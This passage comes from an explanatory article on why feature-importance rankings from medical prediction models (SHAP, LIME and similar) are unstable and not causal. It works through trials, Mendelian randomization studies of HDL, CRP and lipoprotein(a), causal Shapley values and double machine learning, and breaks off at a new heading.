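Changing the model can alter a ranking as much as changing the importance method. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four types of model on ten features from 1,500 UK Biobank participants to distinguish people who had had a heart attack from those who had not. They write that the models agreed on the three most informative features by SHAP, but they also report that BMI ranked third in one model, seventh in another and last in the other two. The four models could therefore have had at most two of their top three features in common.

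LIME's results also differed in direction between models. For one participant, alcohol consumption pushed the prediction towards a heart attack in two models and away from it in the other two. The four models had similar accuracy, but the test set contained only about 300 people, too few to identify the best model with confidence. Salih and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME results depend heavily on the model and on correlations between features.

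Correlated features can swap ranks even when the data and the type of model stay the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports on 50 XGBoost models trained on measurements of cell nuclei from breast tumours. The largest perimeter and largest area of the nuclei had a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. For three other highly correlated pairs, the figure was between 28% and 42%. The paper attributes the order found in any single model to the random seed used in training.

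For these pairs, the useful finding is that the model's predictions depend on nuclear size. A second run might reverse the ranking of perimeter above area.

### Resampled data

Researchers can test whether a ranking repeats by retraining the model on different parts of the same data. *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics* did this for six models that predict blood glucose. The average correlation between the rankings from different parts ranged from 0.49 for XGBoost to 0.68 for CatBoost, both gradient boosting programs. Very roughly, two retrained models would put a random pair of features in the same order between two-thirds and three-quarters of the time, compared with half by chance. The most recent glucose readings, the amount of insulin still active and recent carbohydrate intake were consistently near the top, so most of the changes in rank were further down the list.

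Large samples help rankings repeat. In the UK Biobank study of mortality, Madakkatel and colleagues measured how similar the selected features remained when the data changed. For the top 200 features, the stability score was 0.86 for SHAP, compared with 0.74 for XGBoost's split count and 0.75 for LASSO, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero.

In smaller studies, even a high ranking can be unreliable. *Externally validated explainable machine learning for postoperative recurrence prediction in early-stage NSCLC* describes a lung cancer model in which a measure of airflow ranked second by SHAP. When the researchers averaged permutation importance over five parts of the data, it ranked eighth of ten, with a mean of −0.001. The data included only 52 patients whose cancer returned. The paper calls the feature's importance hypothesis-generating, but even that seems too strong because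 the feature added nothing measurable to the predictions.

A low rank can be just as unreliable as a high one. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) examines an ensemble (a set of models whose predictions are averaged) trained on data from the Framingham heart study. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the top two features in one of the models and ranked at the bottom in others. Blood pressure is among the best-established causes of heart disease, but someone who had trained only a model that ranked it low might have dismissed it.

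### Other hospitals and countries

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, trained a model at one US health system to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and tested it at five others. Its AUC for moderate or severe injury ranged from 0.68 to 0.80. Retraining on local data improved the results, for example raising the AUC for injury of any severity at one site from 0.71 to 0.83. Song and colleagues attribute the loss of performance to differences in risk factors between populations. Differences in record-keeping may also contribute, since only 1,933 of the 38,920 variables at the original site existed at all six.

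The top ten features at the original site included the antibiotic vancomycin and a chest X-ray. Vancomycin can damage the kidneys, but so can the severe infections it treats, so the drug, the infection or both could explain its rank. Having a chest X-ray multiplied the predicted odds by about 1.3, but it is almost certainly a proxy, because doctors order X-rays for patients who are already unwell.

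Because mean absolute SHAP depends on how common a feature is, even a true cause with the same effect everywhere can change rank between hospitals. Rankings can also change when datasets define a feature differently. *Using explainable machine learning for early detection of diabetic kidney disease* compares a US hospital database with records from Rwanda. Complications of diabetes were the strongest predictor in the US data but ranked last of 16 features in the Rwandan data, where the feature covered only complications other than kidney disease. If the US feature included kidney complications, it ranked first partly because it overlapped with the outcome.

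The British and Chinese cohorts in the aortic study had very similar results for hypertension, but not for every other factor. Chronic liver disease had a hazard ratio of 1.25 in Britain and 3.86 in China, where it exceeded that of coronary heart disease (3.53). Yu and colleagues suggest that differences in environment, health care and diagnosis may explain such gaps.

### Stable lists that are not lists of causes

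A ranking's stability depends mainly on how strong the associations are and how much data there is. More data cannot distinguish a feature that causes the disease from one that results from it or shares a hidden cause with it, so a larger study makes a ranking more repeatable without making a causal reading more likely.

*Data heterogeneity in federated learning with Electronic Health Records* compares models that predict acute kidney injury at seven hospital sites. Some features were important only at certain sites. Creatinine measurements were the most consistent, important at nearly every site, because doctors use creatinine to diagnose kidney injury.

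Agreement between similar models is even weaker evidence. Lin, Chien and colleagues cite the similarity between their XGBoost and LightGBM rankings as confirmation that their results are robust. But both programs build boosted trees and learned from the same records with the same 36 features, so they would probably share any error caused by confounding or by the definition of disability.

*Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* reports one of the most stable rankings, from only 165 children. The researchers drew 100 samples from these children, with replacement, and recalculated the SHAP values each time. Each of five features ranked in the top five in 98 to 100 of the samples, and its direction agreed in at least 94%. These features were C-reactive protein, lactate dehydrogenase, two measures of white blood cells, and respiratory distress.

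The first four are blood markers of inflammation or tissue damage, and respiratory distress is a reason for giving a child oxygen. These features are good predictors of which children will need it. But the liver makes C-reactive protein in response to inflammation, so its place in the ranking is no reason to think that lowering it with a drug would keep a child from needing oxygen.

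## Trials and genetic studies of highly ranked factors

The most direct way to test whether a good predictor is also a cause is to change it in a randomised trial and see whether the outcome changes. For some features, researchers can also compare people who inherited, more or less by chance, different genetic variants that raise or lower the feature. Researchers have used these two methods to confirm that some of the best-known predictors of disease are causes, and to find that others, which predict about as well, are probably not.

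### How a trial removes confounding

In the invented example from the section on mathematics, 40% of patients with feature X had a disease, compared with 20% of the rest, and a hidden factor that was far more common in patients with X could explain the whole difference. A trial would assign X at random, so about half of the patients in each group would have the hidden factor, whether or not the researchers knew it existed. If that factor explained the whole difference, 30% of each group would get the disease. If X caused the difference instead, 40% of the patients assigned X would get the disease, compared with 20% of the others.

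Random assignment also rules out reverse causation, because the disease has no influence on who gets X. But nobody can assign age or a past diagnosis. A drug that changes a laboratory value usually changes other things too, so a trial tests only one way of changing the feature. Most trials last a few years and often enrol people who are already ill, whereas a feature may cause harm over decades.

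### How genetic variants stand in for a trial

Mendelian randomization relies on parents passing on one of their two copies of each gene at random. Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012) explain in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* that a person's genotype is therefore independent of non-genetic confounders such as diet or income, and that disease does not alter it later.

Suppose 60% of people with a genetic variant have X, compared with 40% of those without it. If X raises the risk of disease from 20% to 40%, the disease will affect 32% of people with the variant and 28% of the rest. Dividing the difference in disease (4 percentage points) by the difference in X (20 points) gives 0.20, which is the effect of X. If instead a hidden factor explains the association between X and the disease, or the disease causes X, 30% of both groups will have the disease and the estimate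 will be zero.

The method needs very large samples. Here it must detect a difference of 4 points where a trial would look for 20, which takes roughly 25 times as many people. It also depends on three assumptions:

- The variant really does affect the feature.
- The variant and the outcome have no common cause. Ancestry is the usual threat.
- The variant affects the outcome only through the feature.

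Researchers can check the first assumption directly but not the other two. The last one fails when a variant has several effects (pleiotropy). In *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease*, Thomas, Wei and Tall (2021) found that 30% of variants that affect blood fats also affected BMI, type 2 diabetes or systolic blood pressure. Removing every variant with even weak signs of a second effect left only six variants for HDL cholesterol and two for triglycerides, too few to analyse reliably.

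One partial solution is to include several traits in one model, which works much like adjustment in ordinary regression. Another is MR-Egger, which plots each variant's effect on the disease against its effect on the feature and fits a line. If the variants act only through the feature, a variant with no effect on the feature should have no effect on the disease, so the line should pass through zero. An intercept that differs significantly from zero suggests that the variants also act by other routes.

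### Predictors that researchers have tested

The table lists features that predict disease and the results when researchers tested them. The cholesterol figures come from *CANHEART*, a 2016 article on HDL cholesterol, and the genetic estimate for blood pressure comes from Thomas and colleagues. Odds ratios for cholesterol are per standard deviation, and brackets show 95% intervals.

| Feature and outcome | As a predictor | Causal test | Result |
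|---|---|---|---|
| LDL cholesterol, heart attack | Odds ratio 1.54 (1.45–1.63) | Genetic score | 2.13 (1.69–2.69) |
| Systolic blood pressure, coronary disease | Ranked third in the UK Biobank model of Kesar and colleagues | Genetic variants | 1.44 (1.40–1.49) per 10 mmHg |
| BMI, type 2 diabetes | Used in most diabetes risk scores | Trials of weight-loss programmes | Fewer new cases |
| HDL cholesterol, heart attack | Odds ratio 0.62 (0.58–0.66) | Genetic score | 0.93 (0.68–1.26) |
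| C-reactive protein, cardiovascular events | Higher levels go with higher risk | Trial of a drug that lowers it | Hazard ratio 0.99 (0.88–1.11) |
| Lipoprotein(a), cardiovascular events | Higher levels go with higher risk | Trial of a drug that lowers it | No change |
| Tonsillitis, childhood obesity | Listed for children who became obese | Trial of tonsil surgery | No sign of less weight gain |

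LDL (low-density lipoprotein) cholesterol has the strongest evidence of being a cause. Its estimated effect on heart attacks is larger in genetic studies than in ordinary observational ones, probably because variants act for a whole lifetime while a blood test measures one moment. Thomas and colleagues found that different LDL variants had fairly similar effects on coronary disease, so how a variant lowers LDL matters little. Similarly, statins and newer medicines lower LDL in different ways, and all prevent heart attacks. The most recent example is inclisiran, which reduced major cardiovascular events when added to patients' usual lipid-lowering treatment, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026).

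Genetic and trial evidence also supports blood pressure as a cause of cardiovascular disease. In the genetic analysis, each extra mmHg of systolic pressure raised the odds of coronary disease by 3.7%, and many trials have found that several unrelated types of blood pressure drug prevent strokes and heart attacks.

For BMI and type 2 diabetes, the best evidence comes from trials of diet and exercise programmes for people at high risk. In the largest American trial, the programme cut new cases by more than half. The participants also exercised more, so weight loss may not account for the whole benefit. Thomas and colleagues found that 29% of the variants for type 2 diabetes also affect BMI. This is consistent with the trials and would be expected if excess weight contributes to the disease, but the overlap alone does not show which trait causes the other.

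### HDL cholesterol

HDL (high-density lipoprotein) particles can carry cholesterol away from artery walls, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. The odds ratio of 0.62 in the table is as strong an association as 1.61 in the other direction, slightly stronger than the 1.54 for LDL. HDL would rank first based on these associations alone.

Voight and colleagues tested whether HDL itself protects the heart. About 2.6% of people carry a variant of the gene *LIPG* that slows the breakdown of HDL and so raises its level. If the association between HDL and heart attacks in observational studies were causal, carriers would have 13% lower odds of a heart attack (an odds ratio of 0.87). In 20,913 people who had had a heart attack and 95,407 who had not, the odds ratio was 0.99 (0.88–1.11). The researchers then combined 14 common variants into a score. According to *High HDL-Cholesterol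 Paradox*, this analysis used 12,482 cases and 41,331 controls. The odds ratio was 0.93 (0.68–1.26). This interval excludes the observational estimate of 0.62 but does not rule out a smaller protective effect.

Later data changed part of this result. Thomas and colleagues looked at the same *LIPG* variant in successively larger data sets. With 60,801 cases of coronary disease the odds ratio was 0.90 (0.82–1.00), and with 122,733 cases it was 0.90 (0.86–0.95), not far from the 0.87 that the ordinary association had predicted. The variant raises HDL by about 0.24 standard deviations, so the estimate for a full standard deviation is

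exp(ln 0.90 / 0.24) ≈ 0.64

Taken alone, this would suggest that HDL is protective after all. But other variants that raise HDL have the opposite effect.

| Variants that raise HDL cholesterol | Odds ratio for coronary disease per standard deviation of HDL |
|---|---|
| *LIPG*, the variant tested in 2012 | 0.64 (0.51–0.80) |
| *LIPG*, three variants that regulate the gene | 0.87 (0.77–0.98) |
| *LCAT*, two variants | 1.28 (1.19–1.37) |
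| *LIPC*, six variants | 1.28 (1.13–1.44) |

A single causal effect of HDL cholesterol could not explain both halves of this table. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the blood test is a proxy for how well HDL removes cholesterol from the artery wall. The *LIPG* variants may improve this process, while the *LCAT* and *LIPC* variants leave more cholesterol in the particles without improving its removal. Pleiotropy could still distort the *LIPG* result, but *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins* reports that reduced *LIPG* function also raises triglycerides, which would be more likely to hide a benefit than to create one.

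*CANHEART* reports that two types of drug that raise HDL, extended-release niacin and inhibitors of the protein CETP, had consistently failed to improve patients' outcomes in large trials. CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL particles, so blocking it raises HDL. The maker of torcetrapib, the first CETP inhibitor to reach a large trial, abandoned it in 2006 after more patients died on the drug than on placebo. A later CETP inhibitor, anacetrapib, modestly reduced coronary events, but it also lowers LDL, which could account for the benefit.

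HDL can still be useful in a risk score, and QRISK3 includes the ratio of total cholesterol to HDL. Low HDL often accompanies high triglycerides, excess weight and diabetes, so it helps to identify people at risk whether or not it affects their risk itself. HDL also overlaps genetically with such traits, as 47% of HDL variants also affect triglycerides and 31% affect BMI, diabetes or blood pressure.

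The score is misleading when used to predict the effect of raising HDL. Suppose one patient has a 10% risk of a heart attack. With the odds ratio of 0.62, a second patient whose HDL is one standard deviation higher has a risk of about 6.4%. If a drug raised the first patient's HDL by the same amount, a model containing that association would also lower the predicted risk to 6.4%. The 14-variant genetic score implies a risk of about 9.4%, and the niacin trials suggest that the patient might not benefit at all.

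### C-reactive protein and lipoprotein(a)

C-reactive protein (CRP), an inflammation marker that ranked consistently in the childhood pneumonia study, also predicts heart attacks. *ZEUS* (Campbell, 2026) tested how lowering CRP with a drug affects cardiovascular risk in 6,376 patients with artery disease, chronic kidney disease and raised CRP. Half received ziltivekimab, which blocks interleukin-6, a signalling protein that prompts the liver to make CRP. After two years, CRP had fallen by 64 percentage points more in the treated group than in the placebo group. Over a median of 33 months, 17.6% of treated patients and 17.7% of the placebo group had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease.

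The interval around the hazard ratio (0.88–1.11) allows for a benefit of at most about 12%, so CRP itself is unlikely to be an important cause of these events. Earlier genetic studies support this conclusion, because variants of the CRP gene that raise CRP do not raise the risk of coronary disease. The trial is weaker evidence about inflammation in general. In an earlier trial, CANTOS, blocking a different inflammatory signal, interleukin-1β, reduced cardiovascular events in patients who were about ten years younger and had less kidney disease, diabetes and heart failure.

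The ZEUS result is also a setback for Mendelian randomization, which had helped to justify the trial by linking interleukin-6 signalling to artery disease. The trial's investigators note that the most consistent genetic evidence concerns the receptor for interleukin-6, whereas ziltivekimab binds to interleukin-6 itself. The genetic variants and the drug may therefore have different effects.

Lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle whose level is mostly inherited, had even stronger genetic support. Campbell (2026) writes in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* that human genetics had long supported it as causal. The Lp(a)HORIZON trial enrolled 8,323 patients who had cardiovascular disease and high levels of the particle. The drug pelacarsen lowered those levels by an average of 78% but did not delay cardiovascular events compared with placebo, according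 to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026).

The genetic evidence could be right even if the treatment fails. Genetic variants act from birth, while these patients already had diseased arteries when treatment began, so lowering Lp(a) earlier might have worked better. Thomas and colleagues also caution that Mendelian randomization may not estimate the size of an effect accurately and has limited use for predicting the benefit of a treatment. The Lp(a) investigators still urge people to have their level measured, which is reasonable because it can help to estimate risk even if this drug does not reduce that risk.

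### Tonsil surgery and breakfast

Tonsillitis was one of the listed predictors among the children who became obese in the records that Gupta and colleagues studied. If enlarged tonsils lead to weight gain by disturbing sleep, removing them should slow the gain. The Childhood Adenotonsillectomy Trial offers a test of this. *Indications for Adenoidectomy and Tonsillectomy for Obstructive Sleep Apnea* reports that the trial randomly assigned 464 children with obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep, to surgery or watchful waiting and followed them for seven months.

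*Short-Term Weight Gain after Tonsillectomy Does Not Lead to Overweight*, a systematic review, reports that surgery made no significant difference to BMI z-score (a child's BMI compared with others of the same age and sex) in two re-analyses of this trial. In a large cohort study, however, the z-score rose after surgery compared with children who had no operation. The trial's own growth analysis, published in 2014, also showed a larger rise after surgery than under watchful waiting. The review's summary does not reflect this result.

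On either reading, there is no sign that the operation prevents weight gain. If the 2014 analysis is right, surgery may partly explain why tonsillitis predicts obesity. The trial is only a partial test, because its participants had sleep apnoea rather than repeated tonsillitis and were followed for only seven months, whereas obesity develops over years.

Surveys often find that people who skip breakfast are heavier, so a model trained on survey data could easily rank skipping breakfast highly as a predictor of weight. Trials that assigned people to eat or skip breakfast don't support the idea that eating it prevents weight gain. On average, the people assigned to eat breakfast consumed more over the day and ended up slightly heavier. The survey association may come from people who skip meals to lose weight, or from irregular working hours that affect both meals and weight. The trials were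 mostly small, enrolled adults and lasted only weeks, so they can't settle whether breakfast affects children's weight over several years.

### Genetic tests added after a SHAP ranking

Some researchers now add Mendelian randomization to studies that rank features by SHAP values. Large genetic data sets are public and the software is free, so the extra analysis takes little work. It can supply causal evidence that the ranking lacks, but only for the features researchers test and if the method's assumptions about the genetic variants hold.

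Yong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning model based on routine blood and biochemical parameters*, tried to detect early diabetic kidney disease in 3,114 patients from 55 features. Their best model had an AUC of 0.689. The top five features were the triglyceride-glucose index (a marker of insulin resistance calculated from two blood tests), sex, creatinine, globulin and age. The researchers then ran a genetic test on one feature, glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar), which was not in the top five. They report that the test confirmed HbA1c as a risk factor.

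Blood sugar does affect the kidneys, as the diabetes trials in the first section showed, but this genetic test is weak evidence of it. HbA1c is part of the definition of diabetic kidney disease, and the study admitted only patients with a level of at least 6.5%, the threshold for diabetes. Variants that raise blood sugar would therefore be more common in people with the disease than in the general population, even if sugar did no harm to the kidneys. Comparing patients with other diabetics would avoid this problem, but the paper does not say who was in the genetic comparison group. Some variants also change HbA1c by altering how long red blood cells live, without changing blood sugar.

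Yong and colleagues write that the triglyceride-glucose index's top ranking "provides a clear target for early clinical intervention", but they did not test the index genetically. Results for triglycerides in coronary disease show why their claim is premature. Thomas and colleagues found that variants in the gene *LPL*, which raise triglycerides by slowing their clearance from the blood, increased coronary risk (an odds ratio of 1.60 per standard deviation). A variant near *FADS1* that also raises triglycerides was associated with lower risk (0.77). The effect of lowering triglycerides therefore probably depends on how a treatment does it.

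In *Disc inflammation and intercellular communication in shaping the immune microenvironment*, Wei and Zhu (2025) used gene activity in 28 patients with degenerated spinal discs and 28 healthy people to select four genes, ranked these by SHAP, and ran a genetic test on each. Only *KLRB1* had a significant result, which suggested a protective effect, but the paper's conclusion names the other three genes as biomarkers. Wei and Zhu attribute the lack of genetic support for those three to small samples, weak signals or the European origin of the genetic data. These explanations are possible, but they mean that no result could count against the model, which was also the problem with the pneumonia study by Liu and colleagues.

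Wei and Zhu also used a loose threshold for choosing variants, p < 5 × 10⁻⁶. Genetic studies effectively run about a million independent comparisons, so this threshold lets through about five false variants per trait, compared with about 0.05 at the usual cut-off of 5 × 10⁻⁸. They report that every variant had an F-statistic above 10, a common check of variant strength. But for a single variant, a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁶ corresponds to an F-statistic of about 21, so every variant that met their threshold would pass.

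Gu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *The circadian syndrome is a better predictor for psoriasis*, used a US survey of 9,531 adults, 288 of whom had psoriasis, an inflammatory skin disease. They ranked seven components of the proposed syndrome by SHAP and ran a genetic test on all seven.

| Component, in SHAP order where reported | Genetic odds ratio for psoriasis |
|---|---|
| Raised blood pressure | 1.68 (1.19–2.37) |
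| Depression symptoms | 1.39 (1.17–1.65) |
| Large waist | 1.52 (1.34–1.73) |
| Short sleep | 2.03 (1.21–3.39) |
| Raised blood glucose, raised triglycerides, low HDL | Not significant |

A random ranking would put the four features with genetic support in the top four places only 1 time in 35. This is the best evidence among these studies that a SHAP ranking can favour causes. However, Gu and colleagues found no significant association between short sleep and psoriasis in the survey, and the SHAP plot showed no clear direction for it. The genetic test for glucose used only 18 variants, compared with 456 for waist size, so it could have missed a real effect. Variants for waist size, blood pressure, triglycerides and HDL also gave inconsistent estimates, which may indicate pleiotropy.

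The check for pleiotropy adds to the doubt. Gu and colleagues write that the p-value of the MR-Egger intercept was below 0.05 and conclude that pleiotropy did not affect their results, but a value below 0.05 would suggest that it did. They may have meant "above".

The performance of the model behind the ranking also looks too good to be true. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.969, where a useless model would score about 0.03. Its inputs were only seven yes-or-no components and seven background characteristics in broad categories, and the disease was only slightly more common in people with the syndrome (3.9%) than in the rest (2.5%). The score may be this high because the researchers copied the rare psoriasis cases to balance the data before splitting them, which would have put the same patients in both the training and test sets. The paper mentions no such step, but if it happened,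 the SHAP values would partly describe how the model identified individual patients.

Comparing the order of the features is harder than checking which ones trials or genetic studies support. Within the top four, short sleep ranked last by SHAP but had the largest genetic odds ratio. However, the odds ratios use different units, which can change their order. In the coronary analysis by Thomas and colleagues, the odds ratio was 1.48 per standard deviation of LDL and 1.037 per mmHg of systolic blood pressure. With a standard deviation of 18 mmHg, the odds ratio for blood pressure becomes 1.92 per standard deviation, larger than the one for LDL.

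A match is also likely when most candidate features are causes. Thomas and colleagues tested six traits (LDL, HDL, triglycerides, BMI, type 2 diabetes and blood pressure), and all six had a significant genetic association with coronary disease when analysed together. A team that ranked these six and tested only the top one would have reported genetic confirmation whatever the order. As with a literature search, the team would also need to test low-ranked features before treating a match as evidence for the ranking.

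## Methods that add causal assumptions

Most features in a health record have not been tested in a trial or genetic study, so researchers who want causal answers about them must combine the records with assumptions about what causes what. Some methods build these assumptions into the importance scores, while others drop the ranking and estimate one effect at a time.

### Importance scores that use a causal graph

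A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one feature to another means that the first affects the second. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use such a graph to fill in a patient's absent features. Whereas marginal SHAP values draw these from all patients and conditional ones from matching patients, the causal version uses the values that the absent features would tend to have if someone had set the known ones:

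fₓ(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The symbol "do" distinguishes setting a feature from observing it. Setting a feature changes what it affects but not what causes it.

Suppose that half of a population smokes, and that smoking causes hypertension, which affects 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. A model predicts a 25% risk of kidney disease for people with hypertension and 5% for everyone else. Smoking is in the data, but the model doesn't use it. The average prediction is 13%, so the prediction for a smoker with hypertension is 12 percentage points above average, and those points have to be divided between smoking and hypertension.

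If smoking comes first, the expected prediction rises from 13% to 17%, because 60% of people who smoke get hypertension. Adding hypertension then contributes the other 8 points. If hypertension comes first, it gets all 12 points and smoking gets none. Causal Shapley values average the results from the two orders. Asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier method, use only the order that puts the cause before its effect.

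| Version | Smoking's share | Hypertension's share |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 12 points |
| Causal, both orders | 2 points | 10 points |
| Asymmetric, cause first | 4 points | 8 points |

A non-smoker's asymmetric share for smoking is −4 points, 8 points below a smoker's. This difference equals the full effect of smoking in this example, where smoking raises the risk from 9% to 17%. The causal version attributes half of that effect to smoking, and the marginal version attributes none. In a population-level ranking, smoking's mean absolute score is 0 points under the marginal version, 2 under the causal version and 4 under the asymmetric version. Hypertension's score is 9.6, 8.8 and 8, respectively.

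The credit moves to smoking because the researcher drew an arrow from smoking to hypertension. If poverty caused both and smoking had no effect on blood pressure, the records could look the same, but smoking would get no credit in the causal version. The researcher doesn't need the whole graph, only a rough causal order and a judgement about how features at the same place in that order are related. In an example from Heskes and colleagues, obesity and sleep apnoea may share a genetic cause or make each other worse, and the scores differ between these cases.

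Asymmetric scores can also change when a researcher adds a causal arrow of zero strength. In the earlier example of a disease that occurs in people with exactly one of two gene variants, each variant gets a share of 0.25 for a patient with the disease. Adding a zero-strength arrow from one variant to the other changes the asymmetric shares to 0 and 0.5, although the patients and the model stay the same. Heskes and colleagues therefore prefer to average over both orders unless the features have a clear order in time.

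Their one test on real data used bicycle hires in Washington. A day in October and a day in December 2012 had the same temperature, about 13°C, and nearly the same predicted number of hires. Marginal values attributed both predictions to temperature. Causal values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, since 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. This is a more natural explanation, but the data contain no true answer to check it against.

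Even with a correct graph of the features, these scores would not measure causal effects on the disease. The graph describes how the features affect one another, but the link from the features to the disease still comes from the prediction model, including any confounding in it. In Carriero and colleagues' simulated hospital patients, insulin stood in for diabetes, which was not among the model's features. Setting the insulin entry to "yes" would still raise the model's prediction, so the causal version of the scores would still give insulin credit.

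### Genes and tumour stage

van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, apply asymmetric values to genes, which may affect survival by making a tumour more advanced. Once a model includes the tumour's stage, the genes seem to add little. The researchers first simulated a single gene that affected the outcome both directly and through the state of the disease. The model explained 88% of the variation in the outcome, and the three methods divided this differently.

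| Share of variation explained | Marginal | Conditional, all orders | Asymmetric, gene first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Disease state | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

About a third of the gene's gain comes from accounting for its correlation with the disease state, and the rest comes from putting the gene first. For a simple linear model with one gene and one disease state, the paper proves that the share the gene gets when it is put first equals its total effect on the prediction, both direct and through the disease state.

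The change was smaller in real patients. In data on 845 people with colorectal cancer, the best model had a C-index (a version of AUC for the time until an event) of 0.754 on 169 test patients, and 0.731 without the genes. The full model beat chance by 0.254. The genes' share of that was 0.130 when all orders of the variables counted and 0.173 when the genes came first. Tumour stage's share fell from 0.091 to 0.062.

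The model's accuracy is 0.754 however the credit is divided, so the data give no reason to prefer one division. The choice has to rest on the belief that gene activity comes before tumour stage. This is plausible, but gene activity can also change as a tumour advances, in which case some of the causation runs from stage to gene activity. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against interpreting their scores causally without further assumptions.

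### Learning the graph from the records

When nobody knows the causal graph, an algorithm can try to learn it. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two variables are independent when some of the others are held fixed. It can find the direction of some remaining links from colliders, which are variables affected by two others. If two features are unrelated overall but become related among patients with the same value of a third, the algorithm treats the third as a collider. With only one feature and one disease, it cannot determine which affects the other.

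*Causal SHAP* combines this algorithm with Shapley values. It estimates the strength of each arrow, weights each feature's value by its total causal strength, and rescales the results to add up to the prediction. In the simulation where coffee drinking is correlated with lung cancer only because of smoking and stress, coffee scored 0.00, compared with 1.95 for Kernel SHAP. The method gives zero to any feature without a path to the outcome in the graph, so a true cause whose arrow the algorithm missed would also score zero.

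The paper reports an error of 0.017 for Causal SHAP on smoking and stress, compared with 1.64 to 12.9 for five other methods. It labels these figures root mean square errors, but most of them match the sum of the squared errors. The root mean squares are about 0.09 for Causal SHAP and 0.90 to 2.54 for the others, so Causal SHAP was still clearly more accurate. However, the reference values came from running SHAP on the direct causes alone, and the simulation had no hidden variables, as the algorithm assumes. In a second simulation, diet and sleep affected heart risk only through BMI. Causal SHAP gave them values of 0.24 and 2.24, compared with reference values of 0.55 and 3.64.

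The gains almost disappear on real data. The researchers added features to a model in order of importance and measured the AUC after each addition. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and the next best method 0.8589. For colorectal cancer, the scores were 0.6271 and 0.6263. Repeated runs varied by about 0.02, so these differences are not meaningful. Good predictors also raise the AUC whether or not they are causes.

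*Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction* (Hou, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary importance ranking with causal graphs learned from data. The study used records of 7,333 American men, 4,799 of whom had heart failure, and 33 variables such as age, weight and blood tests. One algorithm, NOTEARS-MLP, which uses neural networks and allows curved relationships, classified 12 variables as causes of heart failure and 11 as effects. The ranking by causal strength and the ranking by importance in a gradient boosting model had a rank correlation of 0.89 among the causes and 0.90 among the effects.

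The ranking therefore agreed with the learned strengths but did not separate causes from effects, as Hou and colleagues point out.

There are also good reasons to doubt the graphs. The other algorithm, DirectLiNGAM, assumes linear effects, and it made age the strongest *effect* of heart failure. Of the 22 variables in both graphs, the two algorithms disagree about the direction of nine, including blood glucose and creatinine. They agree on 13, but they would have agreed on about 11 if each had randomly assigned as many "cause" and "effect" labels as it did. Hou and colleagues prefer NOTEARS-MLP partly because it puts age first among the causes, as medical knowledge says it should, so their choice of graph relied partly on knowledge from outside the data.

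Their data preparation adds two more problems. Both algorithms need a continuous outcome, so they used a neural network to replace each patient's diagnosis with a score calculated from the other variables. When the graph shows a variable as an effect of heart failure, it is therefore showing an effect of a score computed partly from that variable. They then removed the patients whom the network had misclassified. Whether the network classifies a patient correctly depends on both the features and the disease, so this selects patients on a collider.

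### Estimating one effect at a time

Double machine learning doesn't need a full graph. It needs a list of the confounders of one feature. Suppose that half of a group of diabetic patients have severe diabetes. Doctors prescribe insulin to 80% of them and to 20% of the others. Kidney disease affects 30% of the severe patients and 10% of the others, whether or not they take insulin. As a result, 26% of insulin users have kidney disease, compared with 14% of non-users. The method removes this difference in three steps:

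1. Train a model to predict the feature from the confounders. For insulin, it predicts 0.8 for severe patients and 0.2 for the others.
2. Train a model to predict the outcome from the same confounders. For kidney disease, it predicts 0.3 and 0.1.
3. Subtract each prediction from what actually happened, and estimate how the leftover outcome changes with the leftover feature.

Among severe patients, the leftover for insulin is +0.2 for those on insulin and −0.8 for those not on it. Leftover kidney disease averages zero in both groups, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. If the records did not include severity, the models would predict a 0.5 probability of insulin and a 0.2 probability of kidney disease for everyone, and the estimated effect would be the original 12 points.

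Dillon and colleagues tested the method on their simulated subscription customers. It correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewals (P = 0.85). For discounts, it estimated a large negative effect when the true effect was small and positive, because the data did not include customers' need for the product.

The list of confounders must also leave out anything that the feature affects. In the simulation, sales calls lead to further contact with the customer, so adjusting for that contact hides part of the calls' effect. When the direction of the effect is unclear, Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to adjust, because adjusting too much tends to hide real effects, while adjusting too little tends to create false ones. This advice is weaker for medicine, because adjusting for a blood glucose reading can make a large breakfast look protective against diabetes, as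 Martin and Haufe's simulation showed.

If nobody measured an important confounder, researchers need some source of randomness. Dillon and colleagues suggest several, including sharp cut-offs in who gets a treatment. The British statin threshold, a QRISK3 score of 10%, could be one such cut-off. Patients with a score of 9.9% are much like patients with 10.1%, but doctors are more likely to offer statins to the second group. A sudden drop in heart attacks just above the threshold would be evidence that statins work, though only for patients near 10%.

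### Imitating a trial

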